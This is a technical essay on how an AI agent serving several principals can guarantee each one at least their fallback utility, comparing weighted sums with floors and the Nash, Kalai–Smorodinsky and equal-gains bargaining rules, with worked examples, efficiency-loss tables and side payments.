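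On a straight frontier, the weights may never settle. Suppose the assistant applies the rule every week to the ten hours, with a step of 0.1 and ties going to Ana. In the first week the weights are equal, so Ana gets all ten hours. Ben is 6 short, so his weight rises to 1.6 and he gets all the hours in the second week. The pattern repeats every five weeks, with Ben getting all the hours in three of them and Ana in two. Ben averages 6 hours a week and Ana 4, which both accept. But if the assistant stopped adjusting in any week and kept that week's policy, one of them would get nothing from then on.

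Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simple monitoring task. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, which gives each place a third of the time. No fixed weights make this the uniquely best policy. If time at the base counts for the most, the robot spends half its time there and too little at the sites. If time at one site counts for the most, the robot stays at that site permanently. If time counts equally everywhere, every policy ties.

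*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the right weights, combine the rewards into one and solve the resulting problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but meeting floors often requires randomising. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train an agent to act under every possible set of weights, and keep updating the weights after training, while the agent runs. They prove that its long-run averages meet every floor with probability 1, provided that some policy exceeds every floor.

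Another option is to store every policy the agent has followed, then pick one at random and keep it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the floors hold only on average over the random pick. In the example with ten hours, Ben would have a 60% chance of getting all the hours permanently and a 40% chance of getting none. His expected utility is 6, so by the definition of vNM utility he should be as happy with this gamble as with his own assistant. He may still feel that the guarantee gave him little protection if the agent picks Ana's policy.

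Lu and colleagues address this by adding entropy to the agent's objective, which makes the best policy unique for each set of weights, as it did for the coin toss between Ana and Ben. Their method produces a single policy that randomises in each state and comes as close as desired to meeting every floor. Greater precision requires more computation. For the simpler of their algorithms, the proven bound on the number of policy updates grows about elevenfold each time the permitted error halves.

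### Testing whether an agreement exists

All these methods assume that some policy meets every floor. When none does, the rule that raises the weight of any principal below their floor keeps raising weights indefinitely. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) describes how the weights on floors that no policy can meet approach infinity. Watching for growing weights during training would be a slow way to find out that no policy is acceptable to all the principals.

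A more direct test is to find the policy that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. All the floors can be met if and only if the smallest gain under that policy is at least zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent then picks the principal who gains least under it. For Ana and Ben, the best smallest gain is 1.40, at (3.40, 9.40). Changing the units of their utilities can change its size, but not whether it is positive, zero or negative.

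The result can also be stated in terms of weights. When the feasible set is convex, no outcome gives every principal a strict gain if and only if there are non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the gains is at most zero at every feasible outcome. If some outcome gives everyone a strict gain, all non-negative weights that aren't all zero give a positive sum there, so none meet the condition. Conversely, if no feasible outcome gives everyone a strict gain, the feasible set doesn't overlap the region where everyone gains. Both are convex, so a straight line (or, with more than two principals, a flat surface) separates them, and its slope gives the weights.

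Suppose Ben's fallback rises to 9.9 while Ana's is still 2, and we use the fallbacks themselves as weights. The highest value of 2a + 9.9b on the quarter circle is 101, but its value at the fallbacks is 2² + 9.9² = 102.01. The weighted gain is therefore at most −1.01 everywhere on the quarter circle, so sharing can't leave both Ana and Ben at or above their fallbacks.

Breaking even may still be possible if the weighted gain can reach exactly zero. Suppose two principals have ten hours to divide and fallbacks of 4 and 6 hours. Equal weights make the weighted gain 0 for every division, but the only division that leaves neither principal worse off gives each exactly their fallback. In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov (2025) look only for strict gains because an indifferent party might veto the deal.

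Aköz and Samsonov prove a version of the test for parties who jointly decide what information to give a decision-maker. They also show why a positive total gain isn't enough. Suppose every possible action gives the first and third parties the same positive gain and the second party a loss of the same size. The total gain is always positive even though the second party always loses. The problem shows up with weights of 1, 1 and 0, which make the weighted gain always zero.

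One of Aköz and Samsonov's examples passes the test even though no single election result gives both parties at least their fallback. A left-wing and a right-wing party each get 3 from winning, 1 if a centrist party wins and 0 if the other wins. The voter wants the best party, which is the centrist one with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the two parties don't cooperate, the campaign reveals which party is best, and each expects 1.1. Whichever party wins, at least one of the two gets less than that. But for any weights, a win for the party with the larger weight makes the weighted gain positive, so a deal must exist. In the deal Aköz and Samsonov describe, the two parties promote an expert who always endorses the best party when it is the left-wing or right-wing one. When the centrist party is best, the expert endorses it three times out of four and otherwise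 endorses one of the other two, with equal probability. The voter follows the endorsement, and each of the two parties expects 1.2.

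## Why do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions respect every fallback?

Even when acceptable outcomes exist, the agent still needs a way to choose among them. With equal weights and floors, it chooses (6, 8), where Ana gets the whole benefit of sharing and Ben gets exactly what his own assistant would give him. Bargaining theory has rules that divide the benefit directly, based on each principal's gain over its fallback. The two best known, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, never leave a principal below its fallback.

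### Multiplying the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash proposed that two rational people would settle on the acceptable outcome with the largest product of gains. For Ana and Ben, this means maximising (a − 2)(b − 8) over the outcomes that give Ana at least 2 and Ben at least 8.

The product is largest at the point on the frontier where a tiny move in either direction leaves it unchanged to first order. If Ana gets a tiny amount more, Ben loses a/b times as much. Her gain raises the product by that gain times b − 8, and his loss lowers it by that loss times a − 2. The two effects cancel when b(b − 8) = a(a − 2). Together with a² + b² = 100, this gives about (4.25, 9.05). Ana gains about 2.25, Ben gains about 1.05, and the product is about 2.37.

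Neither principal can end up below their fallback, because both solutions choose only among acceptable outcomes. The Nash solution also maximizes the product of the two gains, which is zero when either gain is zero, as at (2, 9.80) and (6, 8), and positive when both principals gain. So if some outcome makes both better off, the Nash solution does too. Floors on a weighted sum only keep each principal from falling below their fallback, so Ben can end up with a gain of exactly zero.

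Cara benefits in the same way. In the three-principal example, the equal-weight sum with floors gave (1, 1, 0), where the product of the gains is zero. If the agent takes on the project with probability p and otherwise works for Cara, the outcome is (2p, 2p, 1 − 2p) and the product is 4p²(1 − 2p). This is largest at p = 1/3, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). These are expected utilities, so Cara still has a one-in-three chance of ending at −1.

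Nash's example is a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the value each places on the items, the product of their gains is highest when Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Several trades tie for the highest sum of gains, 18. In one of them, Bill gives up only the book and gets the pen, toy, knife and hat, so he gains 20 and Jack ends up 2 worse off than without a trade.

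### Why the product?

Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought a fair bargain should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves both the feasible set and the fallbacks unchanged, the parties get equal utilities.
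- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of someone's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule chooses.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains available, the rule still chooses it.

Nash proved that his solution is the only rule that satisfies all four. None of them says that nobody may lose, but the proof shows why it follows. For Ana and Ben it runs like this:

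1. Measure both utilities from the fallbacks, and choose the units so that each gains exactly 1 at the point with the largest product. In the running example, divide Ana's gains by 2.25 and Ben's by 1.05. Scale invariance permits this.
2. In these units, no feasible outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing it in with a small probability would push the product above 1, the supposed maximum.
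3. Draw a square that contains the whole feasible set, has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2, and stays the same when Ana and Ben swap places. If every outcome in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal gains and Pareto optimality would then select (1, 1).
4. Remove the outcomes that aren't really feasible. Since (1, 1) remains, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep choosing it.

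The rule has to give both principals the same positive gain in the new units, so neither can end up below their fallback. The equal-weights outcome (7.07, 7.07) gives Ana 2.26 and Ben −0.88 in these units, a total of only 1.38.

According to Kıbrıs, the unweighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a stronger version of symmetry, but not scale invariance. Nash's rule is scale invariant, so it avoids the earlier trouble with units. If Ana doubles her scale, the Nash solution still selects the same outcome.

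The guarantee can also serve as an axiom. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced Pareto optimality with the requirement that everyone gain something, and showed that Nash's solution is still the only one that satisfies all the axioms. This is surprising because the new axiom alone allows very wasteful outcomes, such as leaving both principals barely above their fallbacks, but the other axioms rule these out.

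Suppose a rule gave Ana and Ben gains of (1, 1) although (2, 1) was feasible, as it is in the running example. If we halve all of Ana's gains, every outcome in the new set was already feasible, assuming that the agent can always do less for someone. The new set also contains (1, 1), because halving Ana's gain turns (2, 1) into (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must choose (1, 1) again. But halving Ana's gains only changes her units, so by scale invariance the rule must choose (0.5, 1). These requirements contradict each other, so a rule that satisfies the axioms never passes up an improvement of this kind.

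Roth notes that the result holds for more than two parties. It also holds under the usual form of individual rationality, which lets a party end exactly at its fallback, as long as the rule doesn't always choose the fallbacks.

Symmetry is the easiest axiom to give up, since the principals may have agreed that one of them matters more. The other axioms allow any rule that raises each principal's gain to a power and maximises the product, with larger powers for favoured principals. Giving Ana twice Ben's power leads to (4.81, 8.77), while giving her twice his weight in a sum leads to (8.94, 4.47). Both rules favour Ana two to one, but the powers apply only to gains above the fallbacks, so they can't push Ben below his.

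### A product of two losses

Maximising the product of gains over the fallbacks does not by itself guarantee that each person gets at least their fallback. At (0, 0), where the agent does nothing for anybody, Ana is 2 below her fallback and Ben is 8 below his. The product of −2 and −8 is 16, nearly seven times the 2.37 at the Nash solution. An agent that maximises the product over the whole feasible set would therefore pick the worst available outcome for both of them.

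Nash avoided this by looking for the maximum only "in the first quadrant", where both gains are at least zero. A program that omits this condition can go wrong without ever considering (0, 0). For example, it might improve its policy in small steps from (1, 7), where each principal is 1 below its fallback. The product of the gains there is 1, and lowering either utility raises it, so the program moves away from the acceptable outcomes.

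The mistake can also go unnoticed in testing. In the example with Cara, only she can fall below her fallback, and the product is zero or negative whenever she does, so a search without the restriction still finds (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The error appears only when an even number of principals can fall below their fallbacks at once.

Adding the logarithms of the gains is safer than multiplying the gains. Inside the acceptable region, the sum of the logarithms is highest at the same point as the product, and it falls without limit as any gain approaches zero. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so an outcome that leaves someone below their fallback gets no score. This works only if we take each gain's logarithm before combining them, because two negative gains can have a positive product, such as 16, which does have a real logarithm.

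### Walking towards the ideal point

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, characterised a different rule for two parties. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had proposed it in 1953 as a method for an impartial arbitrator. For Ana and Ben, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from their fallbacks, (2, 8), to their ideal point, (6, 9.80).

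The walk starts at the fallbacks, and each step raises both Ana's and Ben's utility because the ideal point is above both fallbacks, so neither can end up below their own. The walk ends at (4.29, 9.03), where each has 57% of their ideal gain. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so all three must gain equally. The agent takes on the project with probability 1/4 and works for Cara otherwise, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

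With two principals, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always gets at least halfway from the fallbacks to the ideal point. For example, the outcomes (2, 9.80) and (6, 8) are both feasible, so a coin toss between them is too, and it gives the halfway point, (4, 8.90). *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* notes that the Nash solution meets the same minimum.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies Nash's first three axioms but not independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a licence limits what the agent can do for Ana to 5. She was already getting less than that under either rule, so the Nash solution stays at (4.25, 9.05). But her ideal gain drops from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky walk points more towards Ben and ends at (3.97, 9.18), which leaves Ana 0.33 worse off.

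Nash defended his axiom by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain from a large set of possibilities. They should then be willing to rule out other bargains in advance, which leaves a smaller set and the same bargain. The objection is that the lost options may have been part of why the bargain seemed fair. Before they were ruled out, for example, Ana could have pointed out that she was giving up a possible 6.

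Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity axiom. If new options increase what Ben could get at every level of utility for Ana, without changing the most Ana could get, Ben shouldn't end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and the agent can do nothing, follow policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), or randomise among these. Both rules choose (7.5, 7.5). If we add a policy worth (10, 7), the Nash solution moves to it, because the product of the gains rises from 56.25 to 70. Ben loses 0.5 even though the new policy only expands his options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (7.69, 7.69), so both gain.

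The proof that no other two-party rule satisfies these axioms works in the opposite direction from Nash's. It starts with a small symmetric set inside the real one, where symmetry and Pareto optimality determine the choice, and then adds the missing outcomes. Monotonicity ensures that neither party loses when they are added. The original choice is already on the frontier of the real set, so neither party can gain unless the other loses. The choice therefore stays the same.

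Neither rule guarantees large benefits from sharing, and both give less to cautious people. Kıbrıs considers the European Union and a country that wants to join it, which bargain over the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union. The tariff can be anything from 0 to 1, and the country wants it high. If both sides are neutral about risk, both rules set it at 0.5. If the country is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution falls to 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.38, though under either rule the country is still better off than without a deal.

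### Trouble with three

With three or more principals, the straight-line walk can get stuck at the start. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) gives an example that fits Ana, Ben and Cara. Suppose their fallbacks are all 0 and the agent can do one of two projects, do nothing, or randomise among these options. One project is worth 1 each to Ben and Cara but nothing to Ana, and the other is worth 1 each to Ana and Cara but nothing to Ben.

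Each principal could get 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1) and the walk requires equal gains. But Cara benefits from both projects, so her expected gain is always the sum of Ana's and Ben's, and the three gains are equal only when all of them are 0. The rule therefore has the agent do nothing. The guarantee still holds, since nobody is below their fallback, but nobody gains from sharing the agent. The Nash solution instead chooses a coin toss between the projects, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1).

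If the agent can deliberately do less for Cara, the walk reaches (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), even though Cara could gain another half unit without the others losing anything. Kıbrıs's formula for the rule avoids this waste in this example. It maximises the smallest share of an ideal gain without requiring equal shares, which leads to (1/2, 1/2, 1).

However, no repair can keep every attractive property of the two-party rule. Roth proves that with three or more parties, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and monotonicity together, even if monotonicity applies only when the ideal point stays the same. In the example above, every Pareto-optimal outcome gives Cara 1. If the feasible set grows to include every outcome in which nobody gets less than 0 or more than 1 and the total is at most 2, the ideal point is still (1, 1, 1). The larger set treats all three principals alike, so symmetry and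 Pareto optimality require (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Cara therefore drops from 1 to 2/3 because the agent's options grew, which violates monotonicity.

### Equal gains

A third rule, from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), gives everyone the same gain and makes it as large as possible. For Ana and Ben the outcome is (3.40, 9.40), a gain of 1.40 each. The test for an agreement gave the same outcome by making the smallest gain as large as possible. Again nobody can end up below their fallback, because if one gain were negative, all of them would be, and staying at the fallbacks would be better.

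The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule compares one unit of Ana's utility directly with one of Ben's. If Ana reports her utilities on a scale from 0 to 20, the rule equalises the reported gains and moves to an outcome worth 2.80 to her on the old scale, 0.60 less than before. A change of units can push a principal below their fallback under a weighted sum, but not under this rule. The rule can also leave someone with less than half of their ideal gain. Ana gets 35% of hers and Ben 78% of his.

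In return, no one loses under the equal-gains rule when the agent's options grow. Kıbrıs shows that it is the only rule that has this stronger kind of monotonicity, satisfies symmetry, ignores shifts in the zero point of anyone's utility, and never chooses an outcome that everyone could improve on.

The three rules agree when the frontier is straight and both principals value what they are dividing at the same constant rate. With ten hours to divide and fallbacks of 2 and 6, all three choose (3, 7).

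*Bridging the Gap* describes a family of rules, from the economist Joel Sobel, that links these two solutions to the relative utilitarianism that runs from the fallback to the ideal point. Each rule expresses gains as shares of the ideal gains and averages the shares, with a parameter that determines how heavily low shares count. At one end, the rule is the ordinary average, which is relative utilitarianism. As the parameter falls to 0, the rule becomes the Nash solution, and as it falls without limit, the rule becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For Ana and Ben, the three outcomes are (4.10, 9.12), (4.25, 9.05) and (4.29, 9.03), so the choice among them matters little. With Cara it matters a great deal, because the ordinary average protects her only if it is restricted to acceptable outcomes.

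### The weights behind the Nash solution

Since the Nash solution is on the frontier, some weights select it. Once the solution is known, each principal's weight can be set to 1 divided by its gain. This is about 1/2.25 = 0.45 for Ana and 1/1.05 = 0.95 for Ben, so her share of the total weight is 0.319, inside the safe range from 0.170 to 0.429. These weights select the Nash solution because each principal then contributes exactly 1, the weighted gains add up to 2, and, by the second step of Nash's proof, no other feasible outcome scores higher.

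These weights can't replace the bargaining rule, because they depend on its solution. If Ben finds an assistant worth 9.5 to him, the Nash solution moves to (2.59, 9.66), and Ana's implied share falls to 0.212. Because the weights change with the fallbacks, they aren't the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem, so the Nash solution protects Ben by giving up some vNM-rationality. On a straight frontier, the implied weights also leave the ties described earlier.

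The weights guarantee each of n principals at least 1/n of their ideal gain at the Nash solution. The weighted gains add up to n there and to no more than n anywhere else. At the outcome where Ana gets her ideal gain, the others are at or above their fallbacks, so Ana's weighted gain is at most n, and her ideal gain is at most n times her Nash gain. With two principals, each therefore gets at least half of their ideal gain, but with ten, a principal may get only a tenth. In the example with ten principals and a project worth 2 to nine of them and −1 to the tenth, the Nash solution gives 0.9 to each of the nine and 0.1 to the tenth, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 0.5.

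Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, uses the same rescaling to connect the Nash solution to utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Suppose, as in Harsanyi's argument for equal weights, that whoever chooses the policy could turn out to be any of the principals. A utilitarian in this position maximises average utility, while an egalitarian, as Garrabrant uses the word, maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility, while the egalitarian needs the scale and a zero point.

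Utilitarian and egalitarian rules are both vulnerable to extreme scales. Garrabrant illustrates this with two *Sesame Street* characters. If Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, the utilitarian rule gives him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything and never gets more than minuscule utility, the egalitarian rule devotes nearly everything to tiny improvements for him.

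Garrabrant thinks that the probabilities and the zero points are easier to settle than the scales. Once those two are settled, if some policy gives everyone more than zero, there are scales at which the utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the same policy, the Nash solution. With equal probabilities and the fallbacks as the zero points, these are the scales from Nash's proof, at which the Nash solution gives everyone a utility of 1. No policy has an average above 1, so the Nash solution is optimal for the utilitarian. A policy that gave everyone at least 1 and someone more would have an average above 1, so no policy can give the worst-off person more than 1, and the Nash solution is optimal for the egalitarian too.

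Garrabrant at first overstated the uniqueness claim and corrected it after a reader's question. With three people, the choice of scale can make one person so much worse off than the others that the egalitarian considers only that person's utility and is indifferent among many ways of treating the other two. The utilitarian could choose any of these, depending on the other two people's scales. The Nash solution is the only point where the egalitarian and the utilitarian agree if we also require everyone to end up with the same utility on the chosen scales.

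The coincidence is much older. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits it to a 1959 paper by Harsanyi and a slightly more general 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley, and uses it in a further argument for Nash. Suppose that, whatever the scales, each of two principals must get at least the smaller of what they would get from the acceptable outcome with the highest unweighted sum and what they would get from equal gains. At the scales where the two rules agree, each principal must then get at least what the Nash solution gives them. Since the Nash solution is on the frontier, neither can get more, so a scale-invariant rule must choose it at these scales and therefore at all others. Up to a continuity condition, the Nash solution is thus the only scale-invariant rule that meets the requirement for two principals. No scale-invariant rule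 meets it for three or more.

### Wrong fallbacks and missing gains

All these rules protect the fallbacks the agent has been given, even if they are wrong. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but a shared agent may have to estimate them. If it believes that Ben's fallback is 5 instead of 8, the Nash solution is (6, 8), so Ben gains nothing. If the estimate is lower still, he ends up worse off than with his own assistant, even though the agent's records show a substantial gain for him. An overestimate favours Ben. If he convinced the agent that his assistant is worth 9.5, he would get 9.66 instead of 9.05.

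Even a correctly measured utility without an agreement may be the wrong baseline for measuring gains. Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, argue that it is not individually rational to accept less than one could get by acting alone, or less than the lowest utility one would have at any Pareto-optimal agreement. The second condition changes nothing on the quarter circle, where some Pareto-optimal outcome gives Ana 0. But if everything useful the agent could do for Ben also helped Ana, so that no efficient policy gave her less than 4, they would measure her gains from 4 instead of her fallback of 2. They modify two of Nash's axioms accordingly and get a different solution.

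The rules also require that some agreement benefit both people, and Nash considered only such cases. When Ben's fallback is 9.9, no such agreement exists. A search restricted to acceptable outcomes correctly finds none, but an unrestricted search for the largest product returns (0, 0), with a score of 19.8.

Sometimes acceptable outcomes exist, but one principal can't gain from any of them. Suppose the agent could give Ana a gain of up to 5 without affecting Ben, but had no way to help him. The product of their gains is zero at every acceptable outcome, so the Nash solution doesn't distinguish between helping Ana and ignoring her. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana the full 5, because it follows the straight line toward the ideal gains, which are 5 for her and 0 for Ben. To use the Nash solution, the agent has to leave Ben out of the product but keep his floor. This matters more with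 more principals, because a single one who can't gain makes the product zero for everybody.

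## How much total value is lost by guaranteeing every fallback?

Guaranteeing Ben's fallback leaves Ana with less. With equal weights, his floor moves the agent from (7.07, 7.07) to (6, 8), which lowers the sum from 14.14 to 14. The efficiency loss of a rule is the share of the maximum weighted sum that the agent gives up by following it. Here the loss is 0.14 out of 14.14, or 1.0%.

The loss depends on the weights. With safe weights, such as 30% of the total weight for Ana, the floors don't change the policy, so no value is lost. Equal weights would leave Ben below his fallback, so they show how much value is lost when the floors do change the policy.

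### Floors and full bargaining solutions

The table compares the rules for Ana and Ben, first without Cara and then with her. With Cara, the agent again chooses between the project worth (2, 2, −1) and working for one principal alone, and every fallback is 0.

| Rule | Ana, Ben | Sum | Cost | Ana, Ben, Cara | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (7.07, 7.07) | 14.14 | none | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | none |
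| Sum with floors | (6, 8) | 14.00 | 1.0% | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.29, 9.03) | 13.33 | 5.8% | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 50% |
| Nash | (4.25, 9.05) | 13.30 | 6.0% | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 5/3 | 44% |
| Equal gains | (3.40, 9.40) | 12.81 | 9.4% | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 50% |

Floors alone never lose more total value than a full bargaining solution. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains outcomes all leave everyone at or above their fallback, so an agent that maximises the sum subject to floors could choose any of them, and it picks the acceptable outcome with the highest sum. The bargaining solutions can lose more because they also divide the gain, whereas floors only rule out unacceptable outcomes. For Ana and Ben, the Nash solution lowers the sum by 0.84. Preventing Ben's loss accounts for only 0.14 of that. The other 0.70 comes from dividing the gain, which leaves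 Ben 1.05 above his fallback instead of exactly on it.

The total value lost by guaranteeing every fallback depends on how much the others lose when the agent brings one principal up to their fallback. Moving from (7.07, 7.07) to (6, 8) takes 1.07 from Ana and gives Ben 0.93, so the total falls by only 0.14. The agent can make up Cara's loss only by spending half its time working for her instead of on the project. That raises her utility by 1 and lowers Ana's and Ben's by 1 each, so the total falls by 1.

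With ten principals and a project worth 2 to each of nine and −1 to the tenth, guaranteeing every fallback lowers the total value from 17 to 9. The Nash solution lowers it to 8.2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers it to 5, which is 71% less than 17.

A better fallback also increases the loss. If Ben's assistant is worth 9.5 to him, the best acceptable sum is 12.62, which is 10.7% below the maximum. If it is worth 9.9, no policy is acceptable to both, so each keeps what they had and the sum is 11.9, which is 15.9% below the maximum.

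### Where the scale starts, and its units

These percentages depend on where each utility scale starts. Adding 100 to all of Ana's and Ben's utilities changes neither their preferences nor the agent's choices. But it raises the best sum to 214.14, so the loss from the floors drops from 1.0% to 0.07%, even though it is still 0.14 in absolute terms.

One remedy is to count only value above the fallbacks. The outcome (7.07, 7.07) is worth 4.14 more in total than (2, 8). With the floors, the principals still get 4 of that, a loss of 3.4%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions each lose 20%, and equal gains lose 32%. Shifting a scale doesn't change these percentages, because the fallbacks shift too. The percentages are also more useful, because they measure how much of the benefit of sharing an agent the principals give up. When Ben's fallback is 9.5, the floors reduce the total by 10.7% but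 the benefit by 58%. When it is 9.9, they eliminate all of the benefit.

The choice of units is harder to fix. Suppose Ana again reports her utilities on a scale from 0 to 20. The floors still lead to (6, 8), but the total there is now 20, and the maximum is 22.36 at (8.94, 4.47), so the floors lose 10.6% of the total instead of 1.0%. We could instead measure each gain as a share of that principal's ideal gain, which is 4 for Ana and 1.80 for Ben. The plain sum is then highest at (4.10, 9.12), and the Nash solution, at (4.25, 9.05), loses less than 0.1% of the gains, compared with 20% in the original units. The Nash outcome is the same in both calculations, and only the exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's has changed. An efficiency loss therefore means little unless there is some reason for the exchange rate, such as a common unit like minutes, money or lives.

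### When one principal can block everything

The floors can also eliminate all the available value. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or take on a single project worth 100 to Ana, 100 to Ben and −1 to Cara. The fallbacks are all 0. If the agent takes on the project with probability p, Cara's expected value is −p, so her floor forbids any p above 0. The sum is therefore 0 instead of 199. The agent would still have to do nothing if Ana's and Ben's gains were a thousand times larger. Lowering Cara's floor by just 0.01 would add 1.99 to the sum, which is a shadow price of 199. Whether such a small loss should give Cara a veto is a separate moral question.

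The loss arises entirely because the agent cannot compensate Cara. If Ana and Ben each pay her 0.5, the outcome is (99.5, 99.5, 0) and the sum is still 199, so the floor does not reduce it. In the earlier example, the project with the same payments gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), with a sum of 3, whereas compensating Cara with the agent's time gave (1, 1, 0).

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that payments adding up to zero leave no party below its fallback if and only if each party receives its fallback plus a share of the total surplus, minus the utility it already gets from the chosen outcome. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each party therefore ends up with its fallback plus its share of the surplus.

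For Ana and Ben, the surplus at (7.07, 7.07) is 4.14. If they split it equally, Ana pays Ben 3 and the result is (4.07, 10.07). Ben gets more than the 10 he would get from an agent that worked only for him. With payments like this, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give the same result, because the frontier becomes the straight line a + b = 14.14, on which all three rules choose equal gains.

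### When utility can change hands

Such payments require something, usually money, that every principal values at a constant rate in the units the agent adds up. A principal's utility is then the value of the outcome plus the money received, which economists call quasi-linear utility. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, note that cash payments greatly simplify the choice of an outcome, and that when they are possible, the sum of utilities is the only admissible measure of efficiency. The agent can maximise the total first and let the principals divide it afterwards.

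Imperfect payments help too. If money is worth only half as much to Cara as to the others, Ana and Ben have to give up 1 each to make up her loss of 1. The outcome is (99, 99, 0), and the floor reduces total value by 0.5% instead of 100%. But payment may not be possible. Ana and Ben may have no money, the law may forbid the trade, or Cara may object to the project for reasons that no payment would address.

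The principals can also compensate each other with favours. Suppose the agent has a second project, worth 5 to Cara and −1 each to Ana and Ben. If the guarantee applies to each project separately, Cara blocks the first project, and Ana and Ben block the second. If it applies to the agent's whole policy, the agent can do both, which gives (99, 99, 4). The sum is 202, the highest possible, and everyone gains. Applying the guarantee to many decisions together therefore loses less total value than applying it to each one separately, because gains from one decision can offset losses from another.

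Payments work less well when only the principals know what a project is worth to them. Suppose the agent asks Ana, Ben and Cara, hears 2, 2 and −1, and sets payments so that each ends up with 1, which means Ana pays 1. For honesty to be her best strategy whatever the others report, her payment can't depend on her own report as long as the project goes ahead. Otherwise she would report whichever value led to the smallest payment. So she also pays 1 if the project is worth only 0.5 to her. The total value is then 1.5, which is still positive, so the project should go ahead, but Ana ends up with −0.5.

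*Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) proves more generally that if a scheme is efficient, keeps within its budget and makes honesty everyone's best strategy, each person's final utility changes one for one with the total surplus. If n people expect to split a surplus of r equally, their utilities fall below zero when the actual surplus is less than (n − 1)/n of r. With three people and an expected surplus of 3, that threshold is 2, and Ana's lower valuation had reduced the surplus to 1.5. The agent could charge Ana less, but it would then need money from somewhere else to pay Cara.

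### Climate treaties

States negotiating climate treaties face the same problem. Economic models of climate policy often compute the plan that maximises a weighted sum of countries' welfare. But there is no world government to carry out such a plan, and a state that expects to lose from a treaty can refuse to sign it.

Suppose a country can cut its emissions by q units at a cost of q²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the country itself and 9 to the rest of the world. Acting alone, the country does best by cutting 1 unit, which leaves it 0.5 better off than making no cut. Total benefit minus cost is highest at a cut of 10 units. The rest of the world would gain 90 from that cut, but the country would bear a cost of 50 for a benefit of 10, a net loss of 40.

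Without payments, a treaty that leaves no country worse off can't raise the cut above 1 unit, because any larger cut leaves this country with less than the 0.5 it gets without a treaty. With a payment of 40.5, the country is as well off cutting 10 units as it is cutting 1 with no payment. The rest of the world would keep 49.5 after paying, compared with the 9 it gets without a treaty.

Countries in similar positions need no payments. Suppose two countries both have these costs, and every unit that either one cuts is worth 1 to each of them. Acting alone, each cuts 1 unit and gets 1.5. If both agree to cut 2 units, each gets 2, and the total is as high as possible. Each country compensates the other by making its own cuts. Floors without payments therefore lose the most value when the countries that can cut most cheaply have little to gain from a cooler climate.

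### How much a fair division can cost

The veto example shows that guaranteeing every fallback can lose a share of total value arbitrarily close to 100%. Bertsimas and colleagues prove an upper limit below 100% on the share lost by dividing the gain fairly, assuming that the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, that nobody's utility can be negative, and that every principal could get the same maximum if the agent worked only for it. If we treat a utility of 0 as the fallback, every feasible outcome is acceptable. Guaranteeing the fallbacks then loses no value, so the limit applies only to what a fair division loses beyond the guarantee.

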